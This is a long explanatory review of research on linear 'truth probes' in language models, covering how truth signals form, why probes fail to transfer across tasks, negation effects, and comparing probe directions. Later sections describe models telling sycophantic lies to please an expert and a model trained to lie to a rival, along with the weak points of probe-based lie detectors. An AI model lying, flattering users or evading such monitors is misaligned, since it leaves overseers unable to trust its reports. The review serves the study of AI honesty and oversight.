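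They then built a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and trained it on sequences of four items:

subject 1, attribute 1, subject 2, attribute 2

One such sequence is "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". The two attributes, here Paris and Rome, are both correct with probability ρ and both random otherwise. The model has to predict each item from those before it.

Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes. A model that ignores whether the first attribute was correct should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100, or 0.802, every time. A model that checks the first attribute can give it nearly 1 after a correct pair and only 0.01 after an incorrect one. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving per prediction approaches

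H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 when it is 0.8 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. Tracking truth therefore helps most when true and false text are equally common, but it always helps a little unless all the text is true or all of it is false.

### How the toy transformer marks truth

The simplest version of the model compares what it reads with what it has memorised:

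1. When it reads "France", it adds a component for the attribute it remembers, Paris, and subtracts one for France.
2. When it reads the attribute, it does the reverse. "Paris" adds a component for the matching subject, France, and subtracts one for Paris.
3. If the pair is correct, these components cancel, completely so if they are equally strong. After "France, Rome", they don't. The model is left with Paris and Italy added and France and Rome subtracted, so its list of activations is longer, in the sense in which an arrow is longer.
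4. The model then normalises the list, dividing every activation by the list's overall length. Everything else in the list shrinks more after a false pair than after a true one.

Suppose the rest of the list has two components of size 1, one of which marks the position in the sequence, and each of the four leftover components has size 0.5. The length is √2, or 1.41, after a true pair and √(2 + 4 × 0.25), or 1.73, after a false one. Normalisation therefore reduces the position component to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe that reads this component with a threshold of 0.65 will separate true pairs from false ones.

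Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones, because the list is just a sum of contributions from each word. "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" together contain the same words as "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so the two true pairs must have the same total score as the two false ones. No threshold can then put both true pairs above it and both false pairs below.

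After a true pair, normalisation also makes the remembered attribute of the second subject stand out more, so the model predicts that attribute with more confidence. After a false pair, the model predicts it with less confidence.

The "correct" attribute in this model is the one that appears most often with a subject. If the training text usually named the wrong capital, the model would treat the right one as false. This would make its representation of truth less reliable for checking facts but useful for detecting lies, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false.

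When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, it learned in two phases. It memorised the pairs within about 1,000 training batches, and at first gave the memorised answer even after a false pair. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model learned to lower its confidence after a false pair. Making false text rarer delayed the signal. It still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, but not when every sequence was true.

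The same two phases occurred in somewhat larger transformers trained on English sentences. In models trained on ordinary text, the reason for tracking truth holds up better than the mechanism:

- Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer to a question about someone's language about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering it towards "true" raised that probability again.
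- In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training, the share of facts it had memorised rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at the end, while a truth probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two phases overlapped, since the probe improved well before memorisation levelled off.
- Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia. It builds up gradually over many layers.

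### From one relation to many

In these experiments, each training set covered a single relation, such as which languages people speak. In the test on Llama, too, the false sentences and the sentences that followed them were all about languages. Ravfogel and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on many relations would learn one truth signal for all of them.

The mechanism gives some reason to expect a model to use the same truth signal for different kinds of fact. A mismatch leaves a longer activation vector whether the statement is about capitals or currencies, so normalisation could produce the same signal for both. But France has a capital, a currency and a language, so the model would first have to retrieve the right kind of fact. It might do this with different components at different layers, and each could acquire its own signal.

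Joshi and colleagues tested a closely related question with invented arithmetic. Each operation symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Every equation began with the name of the "agent" that wrote it. In one training set, two agents were reliable on all four operations and a third was unreliable on all of them. In the other, each of these agents was reliable on only two operations, and these pairs of operations overlapped little between agents.

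The researchers also included an agent that was reliable on three operations and never used the fourth. When asked to continue this agent's equations for the fourth operation, models trained on the first set gave the true answer. Models trained on the second set tended to give the false one, because the most similar agent in their training data was wrong about that operation. Both sets taught the models the true meaning of every operation, but only the first gave them a reason to connect truth in one operation with truth in another.

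Real models can make such connections. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, to give truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. It then answered 74% of unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%, while training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer to questions that invite misconceptions.

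Some methods of finding a truth direction work less well when the data mixes different kinds of fact. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) paired true sentences with false ones and took the direction along which a small model's activations differed most. The AUROC was 0.79 on one dataset of simple facts but 0.64 when he mixed in questions about misconceptions. He concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. But the AUROC of a standard linear probe, which also scores statements along a single direction, fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. The mixture therefore seems to have changed the direction of greatest difference without preventing a single direction from working fairly well.

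### Truths that do not fit together

If true statements support one another, a model might use this to work out what is true. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that there is "some relatively simple web of truth" that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025) examines this idea in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* and identifies two benefits such a web would bring.

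A model could use what it knows to fill gaps in its training data. For example, if we know that a three-by-three grid contains one X, in the middle row but not in that row's last square, we can infer that the X isn't in the third column. A model could also correct errors, as a detective does when several witnesses tell the same lie, once it conflicts with something the detective knows.

Queloz argues that neither benefit extends fully to ethics and politics. The argument relies on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which can conflict and can't all be measured on a common scale. For example, honesty may require us to tell a friend something that kindness requires us to keep quiet about. Both claims on us may be genuine, and we may reasonably regret whichever we fail to meet, whereas two conflicting beliefs about geography can't both be true. Knowing some truths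 about values would therefore help a model less in inferring others.

Utilitarians and Kantians would reject the premise, since they think moral conflicts are ultimately resolvable. Queloz's examples also aren't logical contradictions. "Honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "Kindness counts against telling her" can both be true, so a model could still reject the negation of each. But it would lack a way to derive the verdict in one case from verdicts in others.

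A model may not favor the truth even when the truth is systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main set gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all the possible errors. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, about what copying the training frequencies would produce. One other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, received slightly less probability than the truth. In general, though, these models gave more probability to more predictable solutions, and a consistent falsehood can be as predictable as the truth.

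Queloz's argument is about how hard it is for a model to reach the right answers. It doesn't imply that the model stores its answers about ethics separately. For example, true and false statements average +1 and −1 on the invented truth axes described earlier, with noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose a model is less sure about ethics, so the averages there are only +0.5 and −0.5.

| How the model represents truth in ethics | AUROC of an ethics probe on ethics | AUROC of a geography probe on ethics |
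| --- | --- | --- |
| Same axis as geography, weaker signal | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Separate axis, equally strong signal | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Separate axis, weaker signal | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Queloz's argument predicts a weaker signal, which fits both the top and bottom rows. So if a probe trained on geography scores low on ethical statements, that isn't enough to establish that the model has a separate representation for them. Researchers also need to know how well a probe trained on ethics scores on the same statements. If both probes score low, the model might simply disagree with whoever labelled the statements.

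Queloz's argument could indirectly support separate representations. If a model can't assess moral claims by how well they fit with other claims, it may rely on something else, such as who tends to make them. It would then assess claims about geography and ethics by different methods, which might produce different patterns in its activations, though that is a further assumption about how the model works.

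### When to expect one representation or several

A model benefits from a shared representation of truth when accuracy on one subject predicts accuracy on another in its training text. An encyclopaedia that is accurate about rivers is probably accurate about chemistry too, so the model can use one estimate of its reliability for both. A newsletter might be accurate about share prices but wrong about vaccines, and a model would predict its text better with two estimates. Training data contain both kinds of source, so a model could benefit from a general representation alongside several specific ones.

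Whether a model learns one representation of truth or several should also depend on how much computation different kinds of claims share. A model can check claims about capitals, currencies and authors by looking up a fact and comparing it with the claim. It has to compare two numbers to judge whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, and it has to judge the parts of a compound sentence to judge the whole. A model can still record the results of different computations in the same format, but it is unlikely to learn to do so unless later layers use those results in the same way.

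The need to reason across subjects would favor a single representation of truth. To predict the conclusion of an argument with one factual premise and one moral premise, a model has to take both into account. If it represented claims as accepted or rejected in the same format for every subject, it could learn how "and", "or" and "if" work once. With a separate format for each of 20 subjects, it might have to learn how to combine claims for each of the 190 pairs of subjects. Neither Ravfogel and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues trained their models on arguments, so their experiments don't show how strong this effect is.

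All three conditions may be weakest for some of the claims that overseers most want to check. Many texts connect geography with history or medicine with ethics, but far fewer connect any of these with what a particular model intends to do or has hidden in its code.

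## Tests of whether a truth probe works on a new task

Training text encourages both shared and separate representations of truth, so it takes experiments to find out which a model has. The usual experiment is to train a probe on one task, such as statements about cities, and test it on another, such as sums. Overseers face a similar problem when they have to assess claims they can't check.

### How a transfer test works

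Researchers train one probe on task A and another on task B, then test both on task B. As with the earlier geography and ethics probes, a low score for the A probe suggests it missed a signal only if the B probe scores well.

Researchers also compare the directions of the two probes, using their lists of weights w_A and w_B:

cosine similarity = (w_A·w_B) ÷ (length of w_A × length of w_B)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60°.

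### Why early probes failed on the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did fairly well on topics outside their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the test on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals. As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These were the results at three late layers of the model:

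| Test sentences | Training sentences | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without "not" | Other topics, without "not" | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other topics, without "not" | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All topics without "not", plus negated sentences on one other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The probes may have detected whether the things in a sentence go together. Such a probe would score "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, because the earth and orbiting the sun go together even when the sentence is negated. The online article *How well do truth probes generalise* suggests that models might represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned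 some feature that matched truth only in sentences like those used for training.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered a more hopeful explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in a model's activations, which we can call the general axis and the polarity axis. True statements lie at the same end of the general axis whether or not they contain "not", but negated true statements lie at the opposite end of the polarity axis from affirmative ones.

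| Statement | General axis | Polarity axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, without "not" | +g | +p |
| False, without "not" | −g | −p |
| True, negated | +g | −p |
| False, negated | −g | +p |

Here g is the strength of the general signal and p is the strength of the polarity signal. A probe can be trained on statements without "not" by subtracting the average false activations from the average true ones. If the axes are at right angles, the probe gives them weights proportional to g and p. Its score for a true negated statement is then proportional to g² − p², and its score for a false one to p² − g². The probe therefore still works on negated statements if the general signal is stronger, can't tell true ones from false ones if the signals are equally strong, and scores false ones above true ones if the polarity signal is stronger.

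If the training set has equal numbers of negated and ordinary statements, the polarity signals cancel and the probe uses only the general axis. Levinstein and Herrmann added only about 550 negated sentences to a training set of about 16,000 ordinary ones, which may be why accuracy improved so little.

Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their method, which learns the general direction, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. But features other than negation might also matter. A reader of their online summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the general direction could be a mixture of other features, which might make it fail on French text, for example. The researchers answered that they could not rule this out, although the direction had also worked on new topics and new kinds of statement.

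### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns whatever happens to separate true from false in its training set, more varied training data might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. Their first probe, trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, classified 82% of new TruthfulQA items correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

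They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which covered three kinds of task missing from the training data: answering short questions, summarising articles and completing sentences. Average accuracy rose to about 70% for LLaMA2-7b-chat and 77% for Mistral-7b. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the improvement came from the variety of the data, not the amount.

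For the LLaMA model, a logistic regression probe reached 69% accuracy without training on the test tasks and 79% with it. It therefore kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when the task was new. This is good evidence that something transfers, though it may not be truth. For many of the datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while the correct ones came with the dataset, so a probe could have done well on several tasks by detecting GPT-4's style instead of truth. The probe also combined activations from several parts of the model, so its success does not show that one layer contains a universal truth direction.

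### Seven tasks and their directions

Researchers can also train a probe on the model's own answers to predict whether they are correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this for a range of question-answering datasets and found that probes trained on one dataset usually failed on others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, set out to explain such failures.

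They used three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven datasets:

- NQ and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions.
- TriviaQA and SQuAD contain questions on general topics, each with a passage to read.
- BioASQ contains biology questions.
- SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K contains harder mathematical word problems.

The models answered the questions, and another language model judged each answer against a reference answer. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each dataset, using activations from the end of the answer, and tested it on the other six. Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked fairly well on one another's questions. In most other pairings, the probe did much worse than one trained on the dataset being tested, and the biology and mathematics probes transferred especially poorly.

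Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes, which transferred well, had one above 0.7. The word "orthogonal" in the title, meaning at right angles, exaggerates how different the probes are. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, two directions chosen at random would nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be far higher than we would expect from unrelated directions, though low for two probes meant to detect the same thing. Some of the similarity might come from features that all the activations share and that are unrelated to correctness.

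More similar probes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues take this to show that the difference in direction causes the failures. But similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer, and the 42 combinations behind the correlation come from just seven probes. In a counterexample from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a TruthfulQA probe and a probe for another dataset, HaluEval, were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. If the angle alone determined transfer, the TruthfulQA probe should have had an AUROC of about 0.5 on HaluEval. It scored between 0.18 and 0.47, depending on the model, so it tended to rank the answers backwards. Cosine similarity can mislead because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a corrected measure that takes this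 into account.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero. The sparse probes were no less accurate, and they were easier to compare because each used only some of the 3,584 activations. TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30% of the activations they used, but most pairs shared less than 15%. This low overlap is weaker evidence that the probes read different signals than it looks, because two probes could read the same signal from different activations. If two activations rise and fall together, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the data can determine which it uses.

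When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the division between correct and incorrect answers was much less visible. But tasks in separate clusters can still have the same truth direction, because the direction from incorrect to correct answers can be the same within each cluster.

### Three ways of combining tasks

Azizian and colleagues next asked whether combining tasks would solve the problem. They tried three approaches, which use the target task in different ways.

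| Approach | Information from the target task | Result compared with the target's own probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train one probe on the other six tasks | None | Much worse |
| Combine the directions of the other six probes | Labels, used to choose how much weight each direction gets | Worse |
| Train one probe on all seven tasks | Labels, used like those of any other task | Slightly worse |

Only the first approach resembles the overseers' problem. Its failure appears to conflict with the results of Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose probes were also tested on unseen tasks. The two studies differ in the number of training datasets, 41 against six, and in who wrote the answers. They also set different standards, since an accuracy of 70% counts as a success if the baseline is guessing, but not if it is the 79% reached by a probe also trained on the test datasets. Both results could occur if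 a model has a shared signal that is weaker than its task-specific signals.

The second approach tests whether the target task's truth direction is a mixture of the other tasks' directions. If it were, some mixture would perform as well as the target's own probe, but none did. So at least part of each task's truth direction is specific to that task. Another part might still be shared, since a mixture could do worse than the target's own probe but better than guessing.

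The third approach performs almost as well as task-specific probes, which we would expect even if the tasks had nothing in common, provided the noise is low enough. The researchers found that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one on all the tasks. This is evidence against reversed directions, but the probes could still share a direction. The researchers argue that the directions must be nearly orthogonal because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. However, directions interfere only if they conflict. If all seven probes had the same direction, their sum would have that direction too, and adding them would work perfectly.

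A more complicated detector did no better than a linear probe on unseen tasks. It contained 16 small neural networks and learned which of them to use for each answer. When both were trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, the detector matched the linear probe but did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task.

Overseers could require a higher score before accepting an answer. The researchers tried to keep the probes from accepting 30% or more of wrong answers on a task the probes weren't trained on. With the usual threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of correct ones. The strictest method reduced the wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the correct answers accepted to 24%.

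### Better transfer in more capable models

A probe might fail to transfer because of the model rather than the probe itself. For example, a weak model might never have learned to treat "not" consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, including animals, cities and Spanish vocabulary, and then tested them on negated statements about the same topics.

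| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The researchers tried four kinds of probe, and the choice made little difference from the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that barely beat guessing passed. All the models also come from one family, and the better ones differ from the weaker ones in training as well as size.

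Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements worked on questions and answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They also generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because simple statements give clearer examples of truth and falsehood than exam questions do.

In another test, the model wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct, so only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. The probe was trained on statements written by people, yet it could identify many of the model's mistakes.

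### How layers and instructions change the direction

Most of these studies examined only one or a few layers of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a separate probe at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its statements ranged from simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France.") to counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund.") and arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

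Probes separated true from false statements about single cities almost perfectly from layer 4. For arithmetic they needed much later layers, probably because the model must compute the answer before comparing it with the one in the statement. A researcher who tested only one early layer might conclude that the model has a truth direction for geography but not for arithmetic.

Between layers 4 and 10, the probes for simple facts ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers they ranked them correctly. The two axes that Bürger and colleagues found explain the change:

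- At layer 7, the polarity axis accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general axis for about 10%.
- At layer 12, the one that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%.
- From the middle layers on, the general axis was the stronger.

By the earlier formula, a probe trained on ordinary statements should get negated ones backwards at layer 7, do no better than chance at layer 12 and succeed at later layers. The balance of the two axes therefore depends on the layer. This may also explain some of the failures Bao and colleagues found, since they tested Llama 3.1 8B at around layer 12.

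At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. These tasks have little in common apart from truth, so the result is hard to explain if arithmetic and geography have completely separate truth signals. Other transfers failed. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. With two cities, the model can avoid counting by checking whether both are in the country named. The drop begins with lists of three, where that check is no longer enough. This failure occurred within a single subject, so truth directions don't simply divide by subject.

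Even probes trained on the task itself did poorly on sums with three operations. The model may be unable to work out such sums while reading, in which case it would not represent whether they are correct, and a probe would have nothing to detect. Harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

The wording around a statement also affects its truth direction. The researchers compared statements on their own with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without these additions were almost at right angles. Adding a question doesn't change what makes a statement about Paris true, so different directions alone can't be evidence of different kinds of truth.

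When the researchers asked the question but left out "Answer", the direction stayed close to the original one, so it seems to change when the model is about to give a verdict. Asking for a verdict also improved some transfers. Without that request, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities, but they scored 0.96 with it. A meaningless phrase of the same length, "Green table running bright", also changed the directions somewhat but didn't improve transfer in this way.

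Studies of other kinds of context have found similar effects. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found that truth directions with and without added context were roughly at right angles in the early layers of four models, but closer together in the middle layers. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a closing sentence that asked the model to think about truths and lies helped considerably. Overseers might therefore get better transfer by asking the model the same question about every claim than by looking for a better probe.

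### Statements a model reads and answers it writes

Some of these experiments test whether a model's activations reveal the truth of a statement it reads (input truth). Others test whether the activations reveal the correctness of an answer it writes (output correctness).

| Study | Who wrote the text | What the probe had to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Other people or programs | Input truth |
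| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Other people or programs | Input truth |
| Poulis and colleagues | Other people or programs | Input truth |
| Orgad and colleagues | The model itself | Output correctness |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model itself | Output correctness |
| Bao and colleagues | Mostly other people, but the model itself for trivia | Both |

A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia" almost certainly has the information to reject it. But when a model writes a wrong answer, it often lacks the right one or has made a mistake while working it out. A probe for output correctness may therefore detect how confident the model is or how hard the question looks. These signs could easily differ between tasks, since forgetting a date is a different sort of mistake from forgetting to carry a digit.

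The models in Azizian and colleagues' experiments weren't told to lie, so most of their wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes, which a lie detector shouldn't flag. The probes' failure to transfer makes it less likely that one detector could catch every kind of error, but it is only indirect evidence about detecting dishonesty. Input truth, meaning whether a statement the model reads is true, is closer to what a lie detector needs because the model usually knows that the false statements are false, although it is only reading them, not asserting them.

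Probes for output correctness are also vulnerable to irrelevant clues. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length, and it will then fail on any task where this isn't so. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such clues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to say whether the added word was right:

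| Model's answer | Added word | Is the added word right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | True | Yes |
| Correct | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

Each answer is equally likely to come with either word, so the probe can't use the answer's length. The researchers trained small neural networks as probes this way on TriviaQA alone, using three models with two to three billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure topics. These probes beat ordinary ones, which are trained to predict correctness directly, in five of the six combinations of model and new dataset. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as we would expect if they relied on clues peculiar to that dataset.

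Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models have a correctness signal that transfers. The signal is modest, and all three datasets test factual recall, where Azizian and colleagues had also found some transfer, so the results don't show that it would extend to mathematics. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the neural networks usually beat linear probes, and infer that a single direction misses part of the signal. But their labels may favour neural networks, because whether the added word is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer, which a linear probe can't work out unless the model already has.

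### What failed transfer can show

When a probe fails on a new task, overseers can't rely on it there. If a probe trained on the new task succeeds, the model had a signal that the first probe missed. The tasks may still share a signal, because each probe is trained to use whatever works best on its own task, which may not be the shared one.

A weak common signal can be very hard to detect in a transfer test. In the earlier invented example with a weak axis shared by all tasks, a probe that used only that axis had an AUROC of 0.66 on any task. But a probe trained on one task relies mostly on that task's own axis, which adds only noise on another task, so its AUROC there is about 0.55. Researchers might conclude from the 0.55 that the tasks share nothing, even though most of the loss came from the probe's weights.

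By contrast, a better layer or better training data corrected the early-layer probes that had ranked false negated statements above true ones. This couldn't have worked if the activations had contained no information about truth.

Failures become more informative as they accumulate. A strong common direction would be unlikely if probes trained on many varied tasks, at every layer and with the same question before each claim, still scored 0.5 on a new task where a probe trained on that task did well. No experiment described here meets all these conditions. Azizian and colleagues left tasks out of training but had only six others to train on, while Poulis and colleagues varied layers and instructions but trained each probe on a single task. The models in both studies had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models in use today.

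Successful transfer also needs checking, because two tasks can share an irrelevant clue, such as the style of GPT-4's false answers. Training a probe on one task does not favor features which that task shares with others, so researchers looking for a common direction have to train on several tasks at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports finding a common direction this way, even though probes trained only on factual statements failed to detect when a model was flattering its user.

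## Experiments that separate shared from task-specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a language model has truth directions of varying generality. Some separate true from false on every subject, some on several, and some on only one. A probe trained on a single task may mix these directions together, which could explain why it misses a direction common to all tasks. A model could therefore have specialised directions even if probes transfer well between tasks, and a general direction even if they transfer poorly.

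### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it on statements of five kinds.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
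| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information "is not wrong" | Telling a jury the correct information "is wrong" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements of each kind except ethics, for which the researchers took 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. They presented each statement to Llama 3.3 70B as if the model had just said it, usually in reply to "Please tell me a fact." They then averaged the layer 33 activations over the reply's tokens and trained linear probes on the averages.

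They also collected sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about science or mathematics and took its answer to be its belief.
2. They asked again, adding a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie.
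3. For an honest comparison, they used the same biography and question, but the expert preferred the answer that the model had already given.

The model agrees with the expert in both the lie and the honest comparison, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model switched its answer only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident. A switch isn't necessarily a lie, because a model that is 55% sure of an answer might reasonably change its mind when a physics professor disagrees.

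The last new dataset, called "expectation-inverted", reverses the usual relation between truth and honesty. The user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. The researchers labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. This label is debatable, since someone who is asked to play a liar and accidentally says something true has arguably failed at the task rather than lied.

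### Which probes transferred

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement. On other kinds, the results varied greatly.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
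| All of the datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every subject has its own unrelated truth signal. Statements about triangles, Peter Pan and juries have little in common besides being true or false. However, outside ethics, the probes could have relied partly on how Gemini worded the false statements.

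The expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Its training labels are the reverse of literal truth, so it probably learned something close to literal truth.

That makes the success of the probe trained on everything more surprising. A linear probe can't use an axis that reverses between datasets, so this one must have found some other signal. One candidate is whether a statement complies with the prompt. True statements comply with "Please tell me a fact", while false ones comply with the instruction to play a dishonest person. A probe trained only on ordinary facts can't separate truth from compliance. If it relied on both, they would partly cancel on the expectation-inverted set, which could produce a score near 0.5.

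*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) deliberately set up a task in which a probe could confuse the truth with the answer the model had to give. The model, Gemma 2 9B, learned a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained it by rewarding it for playing well, until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. The probe may have been reading the required answer, which always matches the true bit in conversations with the ally, so its low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

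This second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may just have recovered a copy of the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a score below 0.5 doesn't mean the truth has disappeared from a model's activations.

If the probe trained on all the datasets relied on what the prompt calls for, it could be a dangerous lie detector, because it might miss lies that a model was instructed to tell. But this can't fully explain the probe's success. In the sycophancy set, the model gives the answer the expert prefers in both the lies and the honest comparisons, so the probe must have used something else to tell them apart.

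### Comparing probes by the scores they give

Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes depends only on their weights, not on the data. This can mislead, because a large weight has almost no effect if the activation it multiplies barely changes. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each token has 8,192 activations per layer, but nearly all their variation in these experiments lay along fewer than 100 directions.

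Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes the variation into account:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) ÷ (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of weights into a row so that it can be multiplied by the matrix. If every activation varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

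Two probes can rank almost all statements in the same order even when their weights point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has weights (1, −5), so their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92. Their Mahalanobis similarity, which takes into account the activations' variances of 100 and 0.01, is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995, because the activation on which they disagree hardly varies.

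The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain why it predicts transfer. If B was trained on the test domain and nearly always separates true from false there, and A's scores rise and fall with B's, then A will separate them too.

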